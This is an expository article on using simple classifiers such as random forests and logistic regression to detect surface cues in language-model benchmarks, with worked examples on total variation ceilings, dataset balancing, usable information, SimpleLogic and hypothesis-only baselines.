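# Simple classifiers as baselines for language-model benchmarks: what it means when a random forest matches a large model

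## What the check is and the argument behind it

A benchmark is a set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, cite benchmark scores as evidence of abilities such as reasoning or truthfulness. Researchers can test that evidence by training a simple classifier, a small statistical program such as a random forest, on some of the same questions and seeing how well it answers the others. The classifier predicts each answer from a few measurable properties of the question, such as its length or how often a word occurs in it. If it scores about as high as the large model, a system can reach that score without reasoning.

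*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a scoring metric that together stand for some phenomenon, the benchmark's target capability. In its example, GSM8K, the target capability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. An item is one question with its correct answer (its label). Bean and colleagues point out that a benchmark's items are in effect a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and a sample can have regularities that the larger set lacks. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score supports claims about the target capability. Only 53.4% of the reviewed articles offered any evidence of it.

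People wrote the GSM8K problems, but many newer benchmarks come from a generator, which is a template, program or language model that produces items in quantity. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) defines one function per task. The function takes a random seed and settings, such as the number of disks in a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and returns a problem. Each of the 44 tasks has more than 10^15 possible problems, and software checks the solutions. Where no formula can produce the items, a language model can write them. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) has a model play workers in different occupations and write requests they might type, then uses another model call to vet the results.

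Many existing benchmarks no longer separate the best models, which creates demand for new items. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found 29 of 60 benchmarks saturated, meaning that the best models' scores are too close together and too near the top of the observed range to tell the models apart. *BenchBench* (Zheng, 2026) notes that fixed test sets also leak into training data and cost a lot to refresh. A generator supplies new items cheaply and at whatever difficulty the designer sets. Wan and colleagues put the cost of their queries at under $1,000, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval, which OpenAI built from the work of human professionals, though they judge GDPval's items to be better. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 31.2% used items from language models and 47.5% added synthetic examples to increase their size. But a generator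 also repeats the same patterns across thousands of items, which is one way that cues to the answers get into a benchmark.

### Running the check

An imaginary benchmark has 1,000 logic problems, each asking whether a conclusion follows from some premises. A researcher draws a sample of the problems, or uses all of them if there are few, and turns each into a row of numbers. The last column holds the label, valid or invalid. The other columns hold features, such as the number of words, the number of premises and how often "not" occurs. The researcher sets some rows aside, trains the classifier on the rest, and has it predict the labels of the rows set aside. The held-out score is the share it gets right. The researcher ignores its score on the training rows, because a flexible classifier can memorise them.

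The held-out score means little without three comparisons. The first is the chance level, the score expected from random guessing, which is 50% here. The second is the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer. If 700 of the 1,000 conclusions are valid, a program that always answers "valid" scores 70%, so a forest that scores 72% has learned almost nothing. The third is the large model's score on the same items. If the forest scored 95% and the large model 96%, that would seriously weaken the case for citing the 96% as evidence of logical reasoning.

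In practice, the check tends to give a less clear result. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran it on VSI-Bench, which has 5,130 questions about videos of indoor scenes. Their random forest used features of the question text, without the videos. It scored 43.0, compared with 34.0 for a baseline built on the most frequent answers to each type of question. On CV-Bench, a benchmark about images, it scored 56.1, compared with a chance level of 41.8. A model can therefore earn some of the score on these benchmarks without seeing the videos or images, but a good deal of the score may require them.

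Brown and colleagues attach two cautions to a classifier's held-out score. The score is a lower bound on what can be found with the same access, because a stronger classifier might find more. The check is also an audit of the benchmark's items, not a fair contest with the large model, because the classifier trains on correct answers to other items from the same benchmark, while a large model usually answers zero-shot, without having seen any examples from it.

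### Trees and forests

A decision tree is a branching series of tests on features. To build one, the program tries each feature and its possible cut-off values, then picks the test that best separates the labels. Suppose the training set is 100 of the logic problems, 50 valid and 50 invalid. The test "does the problem contain the word *not*?" puts 40 problems in one group, 36 of them invalid, and 60 in the other, 46 of them valid. A common measure of how mixed a group is, Gini impurity, equals 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each label. It is 0.5 for an even mix of two labels and 0 for a group with only one. Splitting on "not" lowers the average impurity, weighted by group size, from 0.50 to 0.29. If no other test lowers it further, the program keeps this one and repeats the search within each group, perhaps splitting next on length. It stops dividing a group that has only one label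 or is too small to split. The tests sort a new problem into one of the final groups, and the tree gives it that group's most common label.

A single tree grown this way fits its training items closely, including their chance patterns, and does worse on new ones. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, reduced the problem by growing many trees and making them differ. Each tree gets its own training set, drawn at random from the original with replacement, so some items appear more than once and about a third do not appear at all. At each split, the program considers only a small random subset of the features. Each tree then casts one vote on a new item, and the label with the most votes becomes the forest's prediction.

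Voting cancels errors only if the trees err on different items. Breiman quantified this with an upper bound on the forest's error rate, ρ(1 − s²)/s², where ρ is the average correlation between trees and s is their strength, the average margin by which votes for the right label exceed votes for the strongest wrong one. The bound is loose, but it explains why the method uses random draws, which lower ρ while reducing s only modestly. On a data set of 26 letters, single trees got 19.8% of cases wrong and the forest 3.5%. Breiman also simulated data with 1,000 features that each carried only a little information. A single tree does barely better than guessing on such data, while the forest came close to the best possible accuracy. This matters for benchmarks because several hundred faint hints can together reveal the answer even when no single word does.

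Random forests are also practical. The one Brown and colleagues used trains in seconds on an ordinary processor, and it shows how much each feature contributed, which a benchmark designer can act on. For questions about the size of an object, nearly all of the contribution (0.968 out of 1) came from one feature, the average size of that kind of object in the training items.

### Word counts and other classifiers

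Features for a text benchmark often come from the words themselves. A bag-of-words representation counts how often each word occurs and ignores word order, so "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" get the same counts. An n-gram is a run of n neighbouring words. Counting pairs (bigrams) such as "dog chased", as well as single words (unigrams), recovers a little of the order. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) built twelve feature sets this way for each of nineteen benchmarks. They used unigrams alone or with bigrams, formed them from whole words or word fragments, and recorded for each one a count, a weighted count or only whether it was present. A thirteenth set measured readability and vocabulary variety.

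They fed these features to logistic regression, which is simpler than a forest. It multiplies each feature's value by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a total, z. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns z into a probability. Training finds the weights that make the correct labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights to discourage memorising. A positive weight on "not" pushes every item containing "not" towards the same answer. Logistic regression cannot learn that "not" matters only when "all" is also present, unless someone supplies that combination as a feature, whereas a tree can find it with two splits.

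This work uses two other simple classifiers. Naive Bayes records how often each feature occurs with each label and combines the evidence as if the features were independent. Gradient boosting grows small trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones.

### Measuring how well the classifier does

Cross-validation gives every item a prediction from a classifier that did not train on it. The researcher splits the items into k parts, called folds, trains a classifier on all but one, scores it on the one left out, and repeats this until each fold has been left out once. The held-out score is the average over all items. This avoids wasting data on a single held-out set, and the score doesn't depend on which items happened to be chosen for that set. Closely related items need to stay in the same fold, or the classifier can get an item right because it trained on a near-copy.

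Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is hard to compare across benchmarks with different numbers of options. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula (Po − Pe)/(1 − Pe), where Po is the observed accuracy and Pe is the accuracy expected from guessing. An accuracy of 80% where guessing gives 50% is a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. The same 80% with four equally common options is a kappa of 0.73. In the standard calculation, Pe depends on how often the classifier and the answer key each use a label, so a program that always answers "valid" gets a kappa of 0 however common valid items are. Pacchiardi and colleagues follow a convention in the field that counts values above 0.2 as small but detectable agreement, above 0.4 as fair to moderate and above 0.6 as considerable. Kappa exceeded 0.2 on nine of their nineteen benchmarks, though a kappa of 0.25 is still far from solving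 a benchmark.

On some yes-or-no benchmarks, the classifier gives each item a score, such as how likely it is that a text was in a model's training data. Researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If two positive items score 0.9 and 0.6 and two negative ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the positive item ranks higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off between yes and no, so it can be perfect even when a badly placed cut-off makes accuracy poor.

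### The argument

1. The simple classifier lacks the target capability.
2. The simple classifier scores near the ceiling on held-out items.
3. Therefore a near-ceiling score on this benchmark does not require the target capability.

Treating a high score as proof of reasoning assumes that only a system that reasons could get one. A simple classifier that gets a high score without reasoning is a counterexample. The method it used in place of the capability being tested is called a shortcut, and the features that made the shortcut work are called surface cues.

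Both premises need defending in each case. Pacchiardi and colleagues support the first by arguing that logistic regression on word counts has no capacity to develop the capabilities their benchmarks test. That argument is convincing for formal logic, but it would be less so for a benchmark of whether film reviews are favourable, where noticing words like "dull" is arguably part of the skill. The features matter as much as the classifier, because if a researcher includes a column for "number of valid inference steps", whoever computed that column has already done the reasoning. The second premise depends on a score from properly held-out data, and the conclusion weakens as that score falls. A forest that scores halfway between chance and the ceiling shows that cues can account for half of that gap, but leaves the other half unexplained.

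Even when both premises hold, the large model may still have the capability. If the longest option on an exam is always right, a student who knows the subject and one who has only spotted the pattern will both pass, and an examiner cannot tell them apart by their marks. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, studied models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on data full of cues to the answer. They edited items so that the cue still pointed to the old answer but the rest of the text made a different answer correct, and found that the models did use the rest of the text.

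Matching scores also don't show that the large model uses the same cues as the classifier. The classifier learned them from labelled items, but a large model answering zero-shot would have to pick them up elsewhere, perhaps from benchmark items that leaked into its training data. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that models from some developers did better on the items the classifiers predicted correctly, but they call this evidence inconclusive because those items might just be easier.

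Clever Hans, the horse in their title, was an attraction in Germany in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that it was reacting to the questioner's involuntary movements. It got 50 of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when it could not. A simple classifier that scores well on a benchmark shows that the data contain cues that give the answers away, as the questioner's movements did. Finding out whether the large model uses those cues takes a further test that hides them, as Pfungst's blinders did.

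### Too little information or too little power

There are two quite different reasons for believing the first premise, and they lead to different conclusions.

A classifier may lack the capability being tested because it lacks the necessary information. A partial-input baseline receives only part of each item. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) applies one to a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthfulness with 790 questions, each paired with one true and one false answer. A logistic regression given six surface features of each answer, but not the question, classified 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing (a kappa of about 0.38). A no-access baseline lacks the source on which the score is supposed to depend. For example, if the task is to tell whether a text was in a model's training data, the baseline is a classifier that does not use that model.

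The classifier does not have to be simple when the information is withheld from it. Brown and colleagues also trained a language model with seven billion parameters on the text of VSI-Bench, without the videos. It scored 42.7, up from 24.7 zero-shot. However capable the model is, it cannot use videos it was not given, so this much of the score does not depend on them.

Other classifiers receive the whole item but are too limited computationally to perform the task the benchmark is meant to test. A random forest trained on word counts receives every word of a logic problem but not the word order, so it cannot tell "all dogs are animals" from "all animals are dogs". Its success would show that a model can reach that score without following the argument, but not that any part of the item is unnecessary. This version of the first premise needs more defense, because it depends on specifying what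 the classifier cannot compute with its features. That can be difficult when there are very few distinct problems. If a template yields only forty, a forest can learn the answer to each, and a lookup table of correct answers is a valid way to solve them.

A low score also means different things for a partial-input baseline and for a weak classifier that sees the whole item. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber added a code word to each sentence in a pair, chosen so that only the two words together revealed the label. In the strictest version, a classifier that saw one sentence could do no better than chance, while a model that saw both could get every answer right from the code words without understanding either sentence. A partial-input baseline at chance level therefore shows only that the part of the item it saw doesn't reveal the label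 by itself. A weak classifier that fails on the whole item shows even less, since a stronger one, or the same one with better features, might still find the cue.

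## When a benchmark can be solved without the capability

A classifier's features limit the score it can reach. Anyone who knows how a benchmark's generator works can calculate that limit without training a model, and the calculation shows how a test of reasoning can become solvable without reasoning.

### The best score a set of features allows

Suppose a benchmark has two equally common labels, yes and no. Let f stand for an item's feature values, such as "seven rules, target named twice". Let P(f) be the share of yes items with those values and Q(f) the share of no items with them. The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the two distributions are:

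TV = ½ Σ |P(f) − Q(f)|

The sum is over all possible values of f. TV is 0 if every value is equally common among yes items and no items, and 1 if no value occurs under both labels.

The best rule that uses only f gives each item the label under which its feature values are more common. Its accuracy is ½ Σ max(P(f), Q(f)). The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them, and P and Q each add up to 1, so the expression simplifies to:

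best accuracy = (1 + TV)/2

If one label is more common than the other, the same reasoning works with P and Q weighted by the labels' frequencies, and the floor rises from 50% to the majority baseline.

The best rule requires the exact values of P and Q. A trained classifier has only estimates from its training items, and it may be unable to express the best rule. Logistic regression on length, for example, cannot express "yes if the item is of medium length". A classifier's expected accuracy on new items can't exceed the ceiling and usually falls short of it, although its score on a small held-out set can exceed the ceiling by luck. Apart from luck, a held-out score is therefore only a lower bound on the highest accuracy the features allow. Adding features never lowers the ceiling, because a rule can ignore them.

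The formula doesn't determine which features count as cheating. If f were the full text of each item, TV would be 1 on any benchmark with unambiguous answers, and the best rule would be the answer key. The ceiling matters only when f is too simple for a rule based on it to involve the capability.

### A worked example

A hypothetical program writes reachability puzzles. Each puzzle lists one-way rules, such as "from A you can go to B", and asks whether a traveller can get from a starting point to a target. Solving it means following chains of rules. The program first picks the answer, yes or no, then writes a puzzle to fit. Yes puzzles have 6 to 10 rules and no puzzles have 4 to 8, with each number equally likely. The target's name occurs twice in 90% of yes puzzles and 20% of no puzzles, whatever the number of rules.

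A classifier that only counts a puzzle's rules can get 70% of puzzles right. The answer is always no for puzzles with 4 or 5 rules and always yes for those with 9 or 10, which settles 40% of all puzzles. Counts of 6, 7 and 8 are equally common under both labels, so the classifier has to guess on the other 60% and gets half of those right. The total variation distance (TV) gives the same result. P and Q, the distributions of rule counts under the two labels, differ by 0.2 at each of four counts, so TV is 0.4 and the best possible accuracy is (1 + 0.4)/2, or 70%.

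The number of mentions is a better cue. Its total variation distance (TV) is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so a classifier that uses it alone can reach 85% accuracy. A classifier with both features can do better without ever following a path. It uses the rule count in the 40% of cases where that settles the answer and the number of mentions in the other 60%, for an accuracy of 40% + 0.85 × 60% = 91%.

The designer can remove both cues by drawing the number of rules and the number of mentions from the same distribution whatever the answer. For these features, TV then falls to 0 and the best accuracy falls to 50%. Other features, such as the number of rules that lead out of the starting point, may still differ with the answer.

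### Cues that exist only in combination

Matching each feature separately may not be enough. Suppose the designer ensures that, under each label, half the puzzles are long and half are short, and half name the target once and half name it twice. But the program makes every yes puzzle either long with one mention or short with two, and every no puzzle either long with two mentions or short with one. Length and number of mentions each have a TV of 0, but together they have a TV of 1, and a rule that checks both gets every puzzle right. This is an "exclusive or" pattern, in which the answer is yes when exactly one of two conditions holds (here, the puzzle is long or it has two mentions).

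Testing the features one at a time reveals nothing here, and neither does logistic regression, because its best weights for the two features are both zero. A decision tree can express the rule by splitting on length and then on mentions, since each path from the top of a tree to a final group is a list of conditions that all hold. *Provable Boolean Interaction Recovery from Tree Ensemble obtained via Random Forests* (2021) describes a case where two features act together and are equally good first splits. Half the trees start with one feature and half with the other, and both kinds contain a path that captures the combination.

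Exclusive or is hard for a tree to find. The algorithm that grows the tree evaluates one split at a time, and neither feature separates the labels until the tree has split on the other. If there are no other features, the algorithm has to start with one of the two, and the next split works perfectly. If there are a hundred others, some will separate the training labels slightly by chance, and the algorithm will choose those instead. *Pure interaction effects unseen by Random Forests* (2024) concludes that the standard method will probably miss such a pair when other features are present. Because a random forest restricts each split to a random choice of features, some trees will happen to split on one of the pair, but a researcher who suspects a particular combination does better to add it as a feature.

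### Four conditions

A large model can get a high score from a surface cue, without the target capability, when four things are true:

1. The generator's choices depend on the label.
2. Simple features express that dependence.
3. Few items set the cue and the capability at odds.
4. The evaluated model has some way to learn the cue.

Dependence on the label is easiest to see when the generator picks the answer first, as in the puzzles. In *JustLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a real case. Their generator took the statements for "uncertain" items from outside the argument, and a rule that uses this and the wording, with no reasoning, scores 79.6% on a three-way task. Multiple-choice questions have a similar risk because writers compose right and wrong options differently. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that a model trained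 on the options alone did strikingly well on popular data sets. Working out the answer last doesn't prevent the problem, because if a program scatters rules at random among a fixed set of places, a puzzle with more rules is more likely to contain a path to the target.

The dependence also has to be simple. If a generator left a trace of the answer in a complicated pattern across all of a puzzle's rules, a forest trained on counts would miss it, and a large model might too.

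Items where the cue points to the wrong answer distinguish a model that reasons from one that relies on the cue. In the first version of the puzzles, the best rule fails on 9%, or about 90 puzzles in 1,000, so a model that only follows the rule still scores 91%. Those 90 puzzles are plenty to tell the two kinds of model apart when scored separately, but they make little difference to the overall score.

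The last condition is that the large model can also answer correctly without the capability. If developers fine-tune it (train it further) on the same generator's output, it can learn the cue as a random forest does. If it answers zero-shot, it could instead rely on leaked items or on a general tendency that happens to match the cue, such as answering yes when the target's name keeps coming up.

### Should a single word ever predict the answer?

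In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose a strict standard for tests of language understanding, under which no single feature carries any information about the answer. They call a task that meets this standard a competency problem. With two labels, this means p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ, such as the presence of a particular word. Their example is the word "amazing", which usually appears in favourable film reviews. A writer can also negate it or use it sarcastically, so a competent reader judges it in context. Pacchiardi and colleagues go slightly further and ask that neither single words nor pairs of words predict the answer in a fully controlled benchmark.

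Gardner and colleagues also explain why data written by people tends to miss the standard. In their model, a person thinks of an item at random. If it pairs a certain word with a certain label, such as "amazing" with "unfavourable", the person rejects it with probability r and thinks of another. On average, the person keeps 1 − r unfavourable items containing "amazing" for every favourable one, so the favourable share of items with that word is 1/(2 − r). This share is 50% if r is 0, 67% if r is 0.5 and 100% if r is 1. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change the share but makes the imbalance easier to detect.

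A standard test can detect whether a word is biased toward a label. If the word occurs n times, a share p̂ of those occurrences have the label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias, then the test statistic is z = (p̂ − p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n). The test was applied to SNLI, a data set of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A very large number of words, including "for" and "to", had z-values above a threshold strict enough to allow for testing 28,000 words.

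These words also affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave single words as input to a language model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z for that label with the 50 lowest. The high-z words raised the model's probability for the label by an average of 14.7 percentage points for "implies", 12.5 for "contradicts" and 7.9 for "neither". They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and that the results may not reflect how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

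A statistically significant word may still not be a useful cue. The threshold for 28,000 words is a z of about 5. On a task with two labels, a word seen 100 times reaches that threshold if it appears with one label 75% of the time, but a word seen 10,000 times needs only 52.5%. A classifier gains almost nothing from a single 52.5% cue, though hundreds of them together can help.

Others dispute the standard itself. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy language to show that a word can correlate with the label even though changing the word would never change the label, and that a word can be uncorrelated with the label even though changing it would. For instance, "not" could be equally common in favourable and unfavourable reviews, although deleting it reverses the meaning. Eisenstein concludes that telling harmful correlations from harmless ones requires knowledge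 of the subject. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that the correct answer depends on many correlated features, so it is a mistake to require either that these features carry no information or that a model ignore them.

These objections are convincing against the claim that all single-word correlations are spurious. They are weaker against using the standard to design a reasoning benchmark, where no single word should determine the answer. Even there, the standard protects against only some classifiers. If the labels are balanced and no word's presence predicts the answer by itself, logistic regression on word presence has nothing to learn, but a random forest may still find combinations of words that predict the answer. The exclusive-or puzzles meet the standard for length and mentions, since neither predicts the answer alone, yet the two together determine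 it completely.

### The limits of balancing

The usual remedy is to balance a data set by adding, editing or removing items until the cues no longer predict the labels. Gardner and colleagues analysed editing, in which someone makes a small change to an existing item and labels the result. Under strong assumptions of independence, this removes single-word cues if the label reverses in half of the edits that affect each word. When annotators edited BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the rate for a typical word was 43%, and almost no word remained a detectable cue in the edited items. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, which tends to turn a cue for one answer into a cue for the other, and the cues were about as common afterwards as before.

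*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that balancing a dataset never fully succeeds. Its first example has four training items: "very good" and "not bad" are favourable, and "very bad" and "not good" are unfavourable. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set is balanced for single words. A model could still memorise the four pairs instead of learning what "not" means. It would then read "not very good" as favourable, because that phrase contains "very good".

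Balancing pairs as well would close this gap, but it can also remove what the model was meant to learn. In a data set that teaches exclusive or, only the pairs carry information about the label. To balance them, a designer would have to add each pair again with the opposite label, and then nothing would predict the label. Likewise, if every combination of words up to the length of the longest text is balanced, no signal remains. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing could remove the cues but keep the signal.

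Balancing every feature of a benchmark would mean that the same item appears with both answers, so neither could be correct. A designer therefore has to choose which features to balance. For generated puzzles, a reasonable choice is to balance the features that a program can compute without following any rules, such as counts and word pairs, so that only features like whether a path exists predict the answer. Choosing which features to balance is much harder for ordinary language.

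Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that balancing is undesirable because people rely on defaults, such as the assumption that an elephant is taller than a zebra, and a model trained on fully balanced data would never learn them. This is a good argument about training data. It is weaker for benchmarks, since models don't have to learn from them, unless the benchmark is meant to measure knowledge of defaults.

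Schwartz and Stanovsky also describe an arms race in which designers remove the items that current models find easy and larger models then solve the rest. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, the best score rose from 47% to 93%. They attribute such gains to models finding subtler cues, but better understanding would also raise the scores, and we can't tell from the scores which happened. One of their proposals is to replace fine-tuning on large training sets with zero-shot answering or a few examples. This removes the easiest way for a model to learn a benchmark's cues, though they note that the model may already have learned some from its original training text.

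### Information that a given classifier can use

Total variation measures what an ideal rule could do with a few features, while *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) covers what a limited classifier can do with the whole item. The paper starts with the example of encrypted messages. In Claude Shannon's information theory, an encrypted message carries as much information about the sender's plans as the original does, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But the message is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it.

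Their measure therefore depends on a family V of permitted models, such as all logistic regressions on a given set of features. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise about the label Y that any model in V can achieve after seeing the item X, where surprise is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave the correct label. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for models that don't see the item. The usable information is the difference, in bits:

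I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's measure. With a smaller V, processing the item can increase the usable information, as decryption does, but it can never increase Shannon's measure. In the exclusive-or puzzles, the two features together carry one full bit about the answer, and a logistic regression can use none of it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes more generally that data that encode a label in a highly nonlinear form can contain a lot of information that linear models cannot use.

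In the first version of the reachability puzzles, an ideal classifier can extract about 0.40 bits from the number of rules and about 0.40 from the number of mentions. Together the two features provide about 0.64 bits out of a possible 1. The best accuracy is 70% with the rule count and 85% with the mention count. These differ because the rule count determines the answer to 40% of the puzzles and gives no information about the rest, while the mention count gives a fairly good hint on all of them. A researcher who wants to know how much of a model's accuracy a cue could explain should therefore look at the accuracy the cue allows, not the bits it provides.

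Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, used the theory to examine data sets. They trained BERT, an early Google language model, with and without some part of the input and compared the usable information. On SNLI, complete sentence pairs gave between 1.06 and 1.31 bits depending on the label, out of a maximum of 1.58 for three equally common labels. The same pairs with their words in random order still gave between 0.98 and 1.22. BERT therefore needs very little information about word order to do well on SNLI, even though the meaning of a sentence depends on it. In a hate-speech data set, the full posts gave 0.72 bits, and keeping only the words in them that were on a list of 50 potentially offensive words gave 0.49.

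Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that a larger family of models can always use at least as much information as a smaller one inside it, provided both can represent how common the labels are. They conclude that estimating a data set's difficulty doesn't require testing simple models. Finding shortcuts does, because a powerful model's high estimate of usable information could come from cues or from the capability. Only the estimate for a family too weak to have the capability can separate the two. Xu and colleagues' error bounds are also tighter for simple families on the same number of items.

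However, the theory doesn't establish which families lack the capability. A model that relies on the 50 offensive words will miss subtle hate speech, but recognising a slur is surely part of the task.

### Learning logic from examples

In SimpleLogic, the benchmark introduced in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), the cues come from logic itself. Each problem contains some facts ("Alice is happy"), some rules ("If happy and kind, calm") and a further statement, and the model must decide whether the statement follows. The adjectives come from a list of 150, and their meanings don't affect the answer. A rule has one to three conditions, and a problem takes at most six steps of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues proved that BERT is powerful enough for the task by setting its weights by hand so that it solved every problem.

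They then tried to train BERT to do it, with problems generated in two ways. Rule-Priority draws the facts and rules at random and works out the answer. Label-Priority first decides which statements are true and then draws facts and rules to match. Either method can produce any problem in SimpleLogic, and each data set had 560,000 problems, split into training, validation and test sets. A model that had learned to reason should do equally well on both. The results, as accuracy in per cent, were these:

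| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 96.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 54.2 | 69.2 |

BERT was nearly perfect on new problems from the generator it had trained on, but sometimes little better than guessing on harder problems from the other generator. Training on both sets together did not fix this. The model trained on both scored at least 95.6% at every depth on the kinds of problems it had trained on, but only 55.2% on six-step problems from a slightly altered version of Label-Priority. So if the training and test items come from the same generator, a near-perfect held-out score is weak evidence of reasoning, even when the data cover every kind of problem.

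One of the cues is the number of rules. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so the answer tends to be yes more often for problems with more rules. In the Rule-Priority data, the answer was yes for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. The cue is unintentional and will appear in almost any natural way of sampling such problems. Zhang and colleagues found similar patterns for the number of facts and the average number of conditions in a rule.

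To see whether BERT used the rule count, they discarded problems until yes and no answers were equally common at each count up to 80. The original model's accuracy at six steps fell from 95.5% on ordinary problems to 88.3% on balanced ones. Their claim that only reliance on the rule count can explain the drop is slightly too strong, because the balanced problems also seem to be harder. Even a model trained on balanced problems scored lower on them (94.4%) than on ordinary ones (97.0%). But that gap is much smaller, and training on balanced problems raised accuracy on six-step Label-Priority problems from 57.3% to 68.1%.

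Removing several cues at once by discarding problems soon requires generating many more problems than are kept. Among Rule-Priority problems with 15 facts, 90.8% have the answer yes. The share rises to 97.5% among those with a certain average rule length, and to 99.1% when the number of rules is also fixed at 58. With only 0.9% of a group answered no, a designer has to generate about 0.5/0.009, or 56, times as many problems to get a balanced group of the same size. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such cues is infeasible, but this calculation assumes that problems are generated at random and the surplus discarded. A program could instead generate matched pairs, changing one condition in a problem so that the answer flips while every count stays the same. This method would still miss any cue that the designer had not listed, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that some cues are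 too complex for a person to specify. A forest trained on simple counts would probably miss those too.

These results come from a small, early model. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, repeated the experiment with broadly the same outcome, then tried two remedies. Training a similar model to write out whole proofs didn't help much. When trained on Rule-Priority problems, it scored 84.5% on them and 75.2% on Label-Priority ones. Training it to produce one proof step at a time, while a conventional program applied each step and kept track of what had been proved, gave over 99.8% on every combination of training and test data. The conventional program does part of the reasoning in that system, but the result shows that reliance on the cues can be avoided. *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) is less encouraging about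 learning from examples alone, since its models failed to learn negation systematically.

In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, Roy, M and colleagues (2025) later tested several large models on SimpleLogic-style problems of up to 11 steps, written with either ordinary words or random strings of characters. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 100% on both versions zero-shot. An imperfect cue such as the rule count cannot produce a perfect score, and GPT-5 had no training set from this generator from which to learn the cue. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 93% with words but 65% with random strings, so its performance depended on the surface form. Small models the researchers fine-tuned on 40,000 problems scored 71% to 76% with words and 53% to 61% with random strings. By October 2026, *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) had reported near-perfect results for reasoning models, which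 are trained to work through a problem before answering, wherever everyday reasoning agrees with textbook logic.

A theoretical result in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) suggests one reason for the change. The paper studies a simplified model that writes out intermediate steps and receives a reward only for a correct final answer. It proves that the model learns to move step by step towards the solution, provided the training data include enough easy problems. BERT had to answer in a single pass, without writing out steps. A small model fine-tuned on SimpleLogic can still learn the cues in its problems, but those cues cannot account for GPT-5's score.

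## Classifiers that see only the answers

SimpleLogic's cues were in the problems. Benchmarks that supply possible answers can also have cues in the answers, and researchers look for these with partial-input baselines that leave out the question. Such a baseline may do well because the right answers happen to differ from the wrong ones in some feature of their wording, such as length, or because they are recognisable as true without the question. Much of the disagreement about these studies is over which explanation is correct.

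### Hypothesis-only baselines

The method became well known in natural language inference, the task SNLI tests, where the first sentence of each pair is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. To build SNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and had them write one hypothesis for each of the three labels. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, using words and word pairs as features. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for a majority baseline. On MultiNLI, a similar data set with more varied text, it scored about 53%, compared with 35% for the baseline.

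The workers had habits for writing each kind of hypothesis. To contradict a caption, they often negated it or wrote that someone was asleep. For a hypothesis that might or might not be true, they added a purpose or a detail such as "tall" or "sad", which also made the hypothesis longer. For one that had to be true, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged these habits. Their example premise was about two dogs running through a field, and the example hypotheses included the phrases "animals outdoors", "to catch a stick" and "sitting on a couch".

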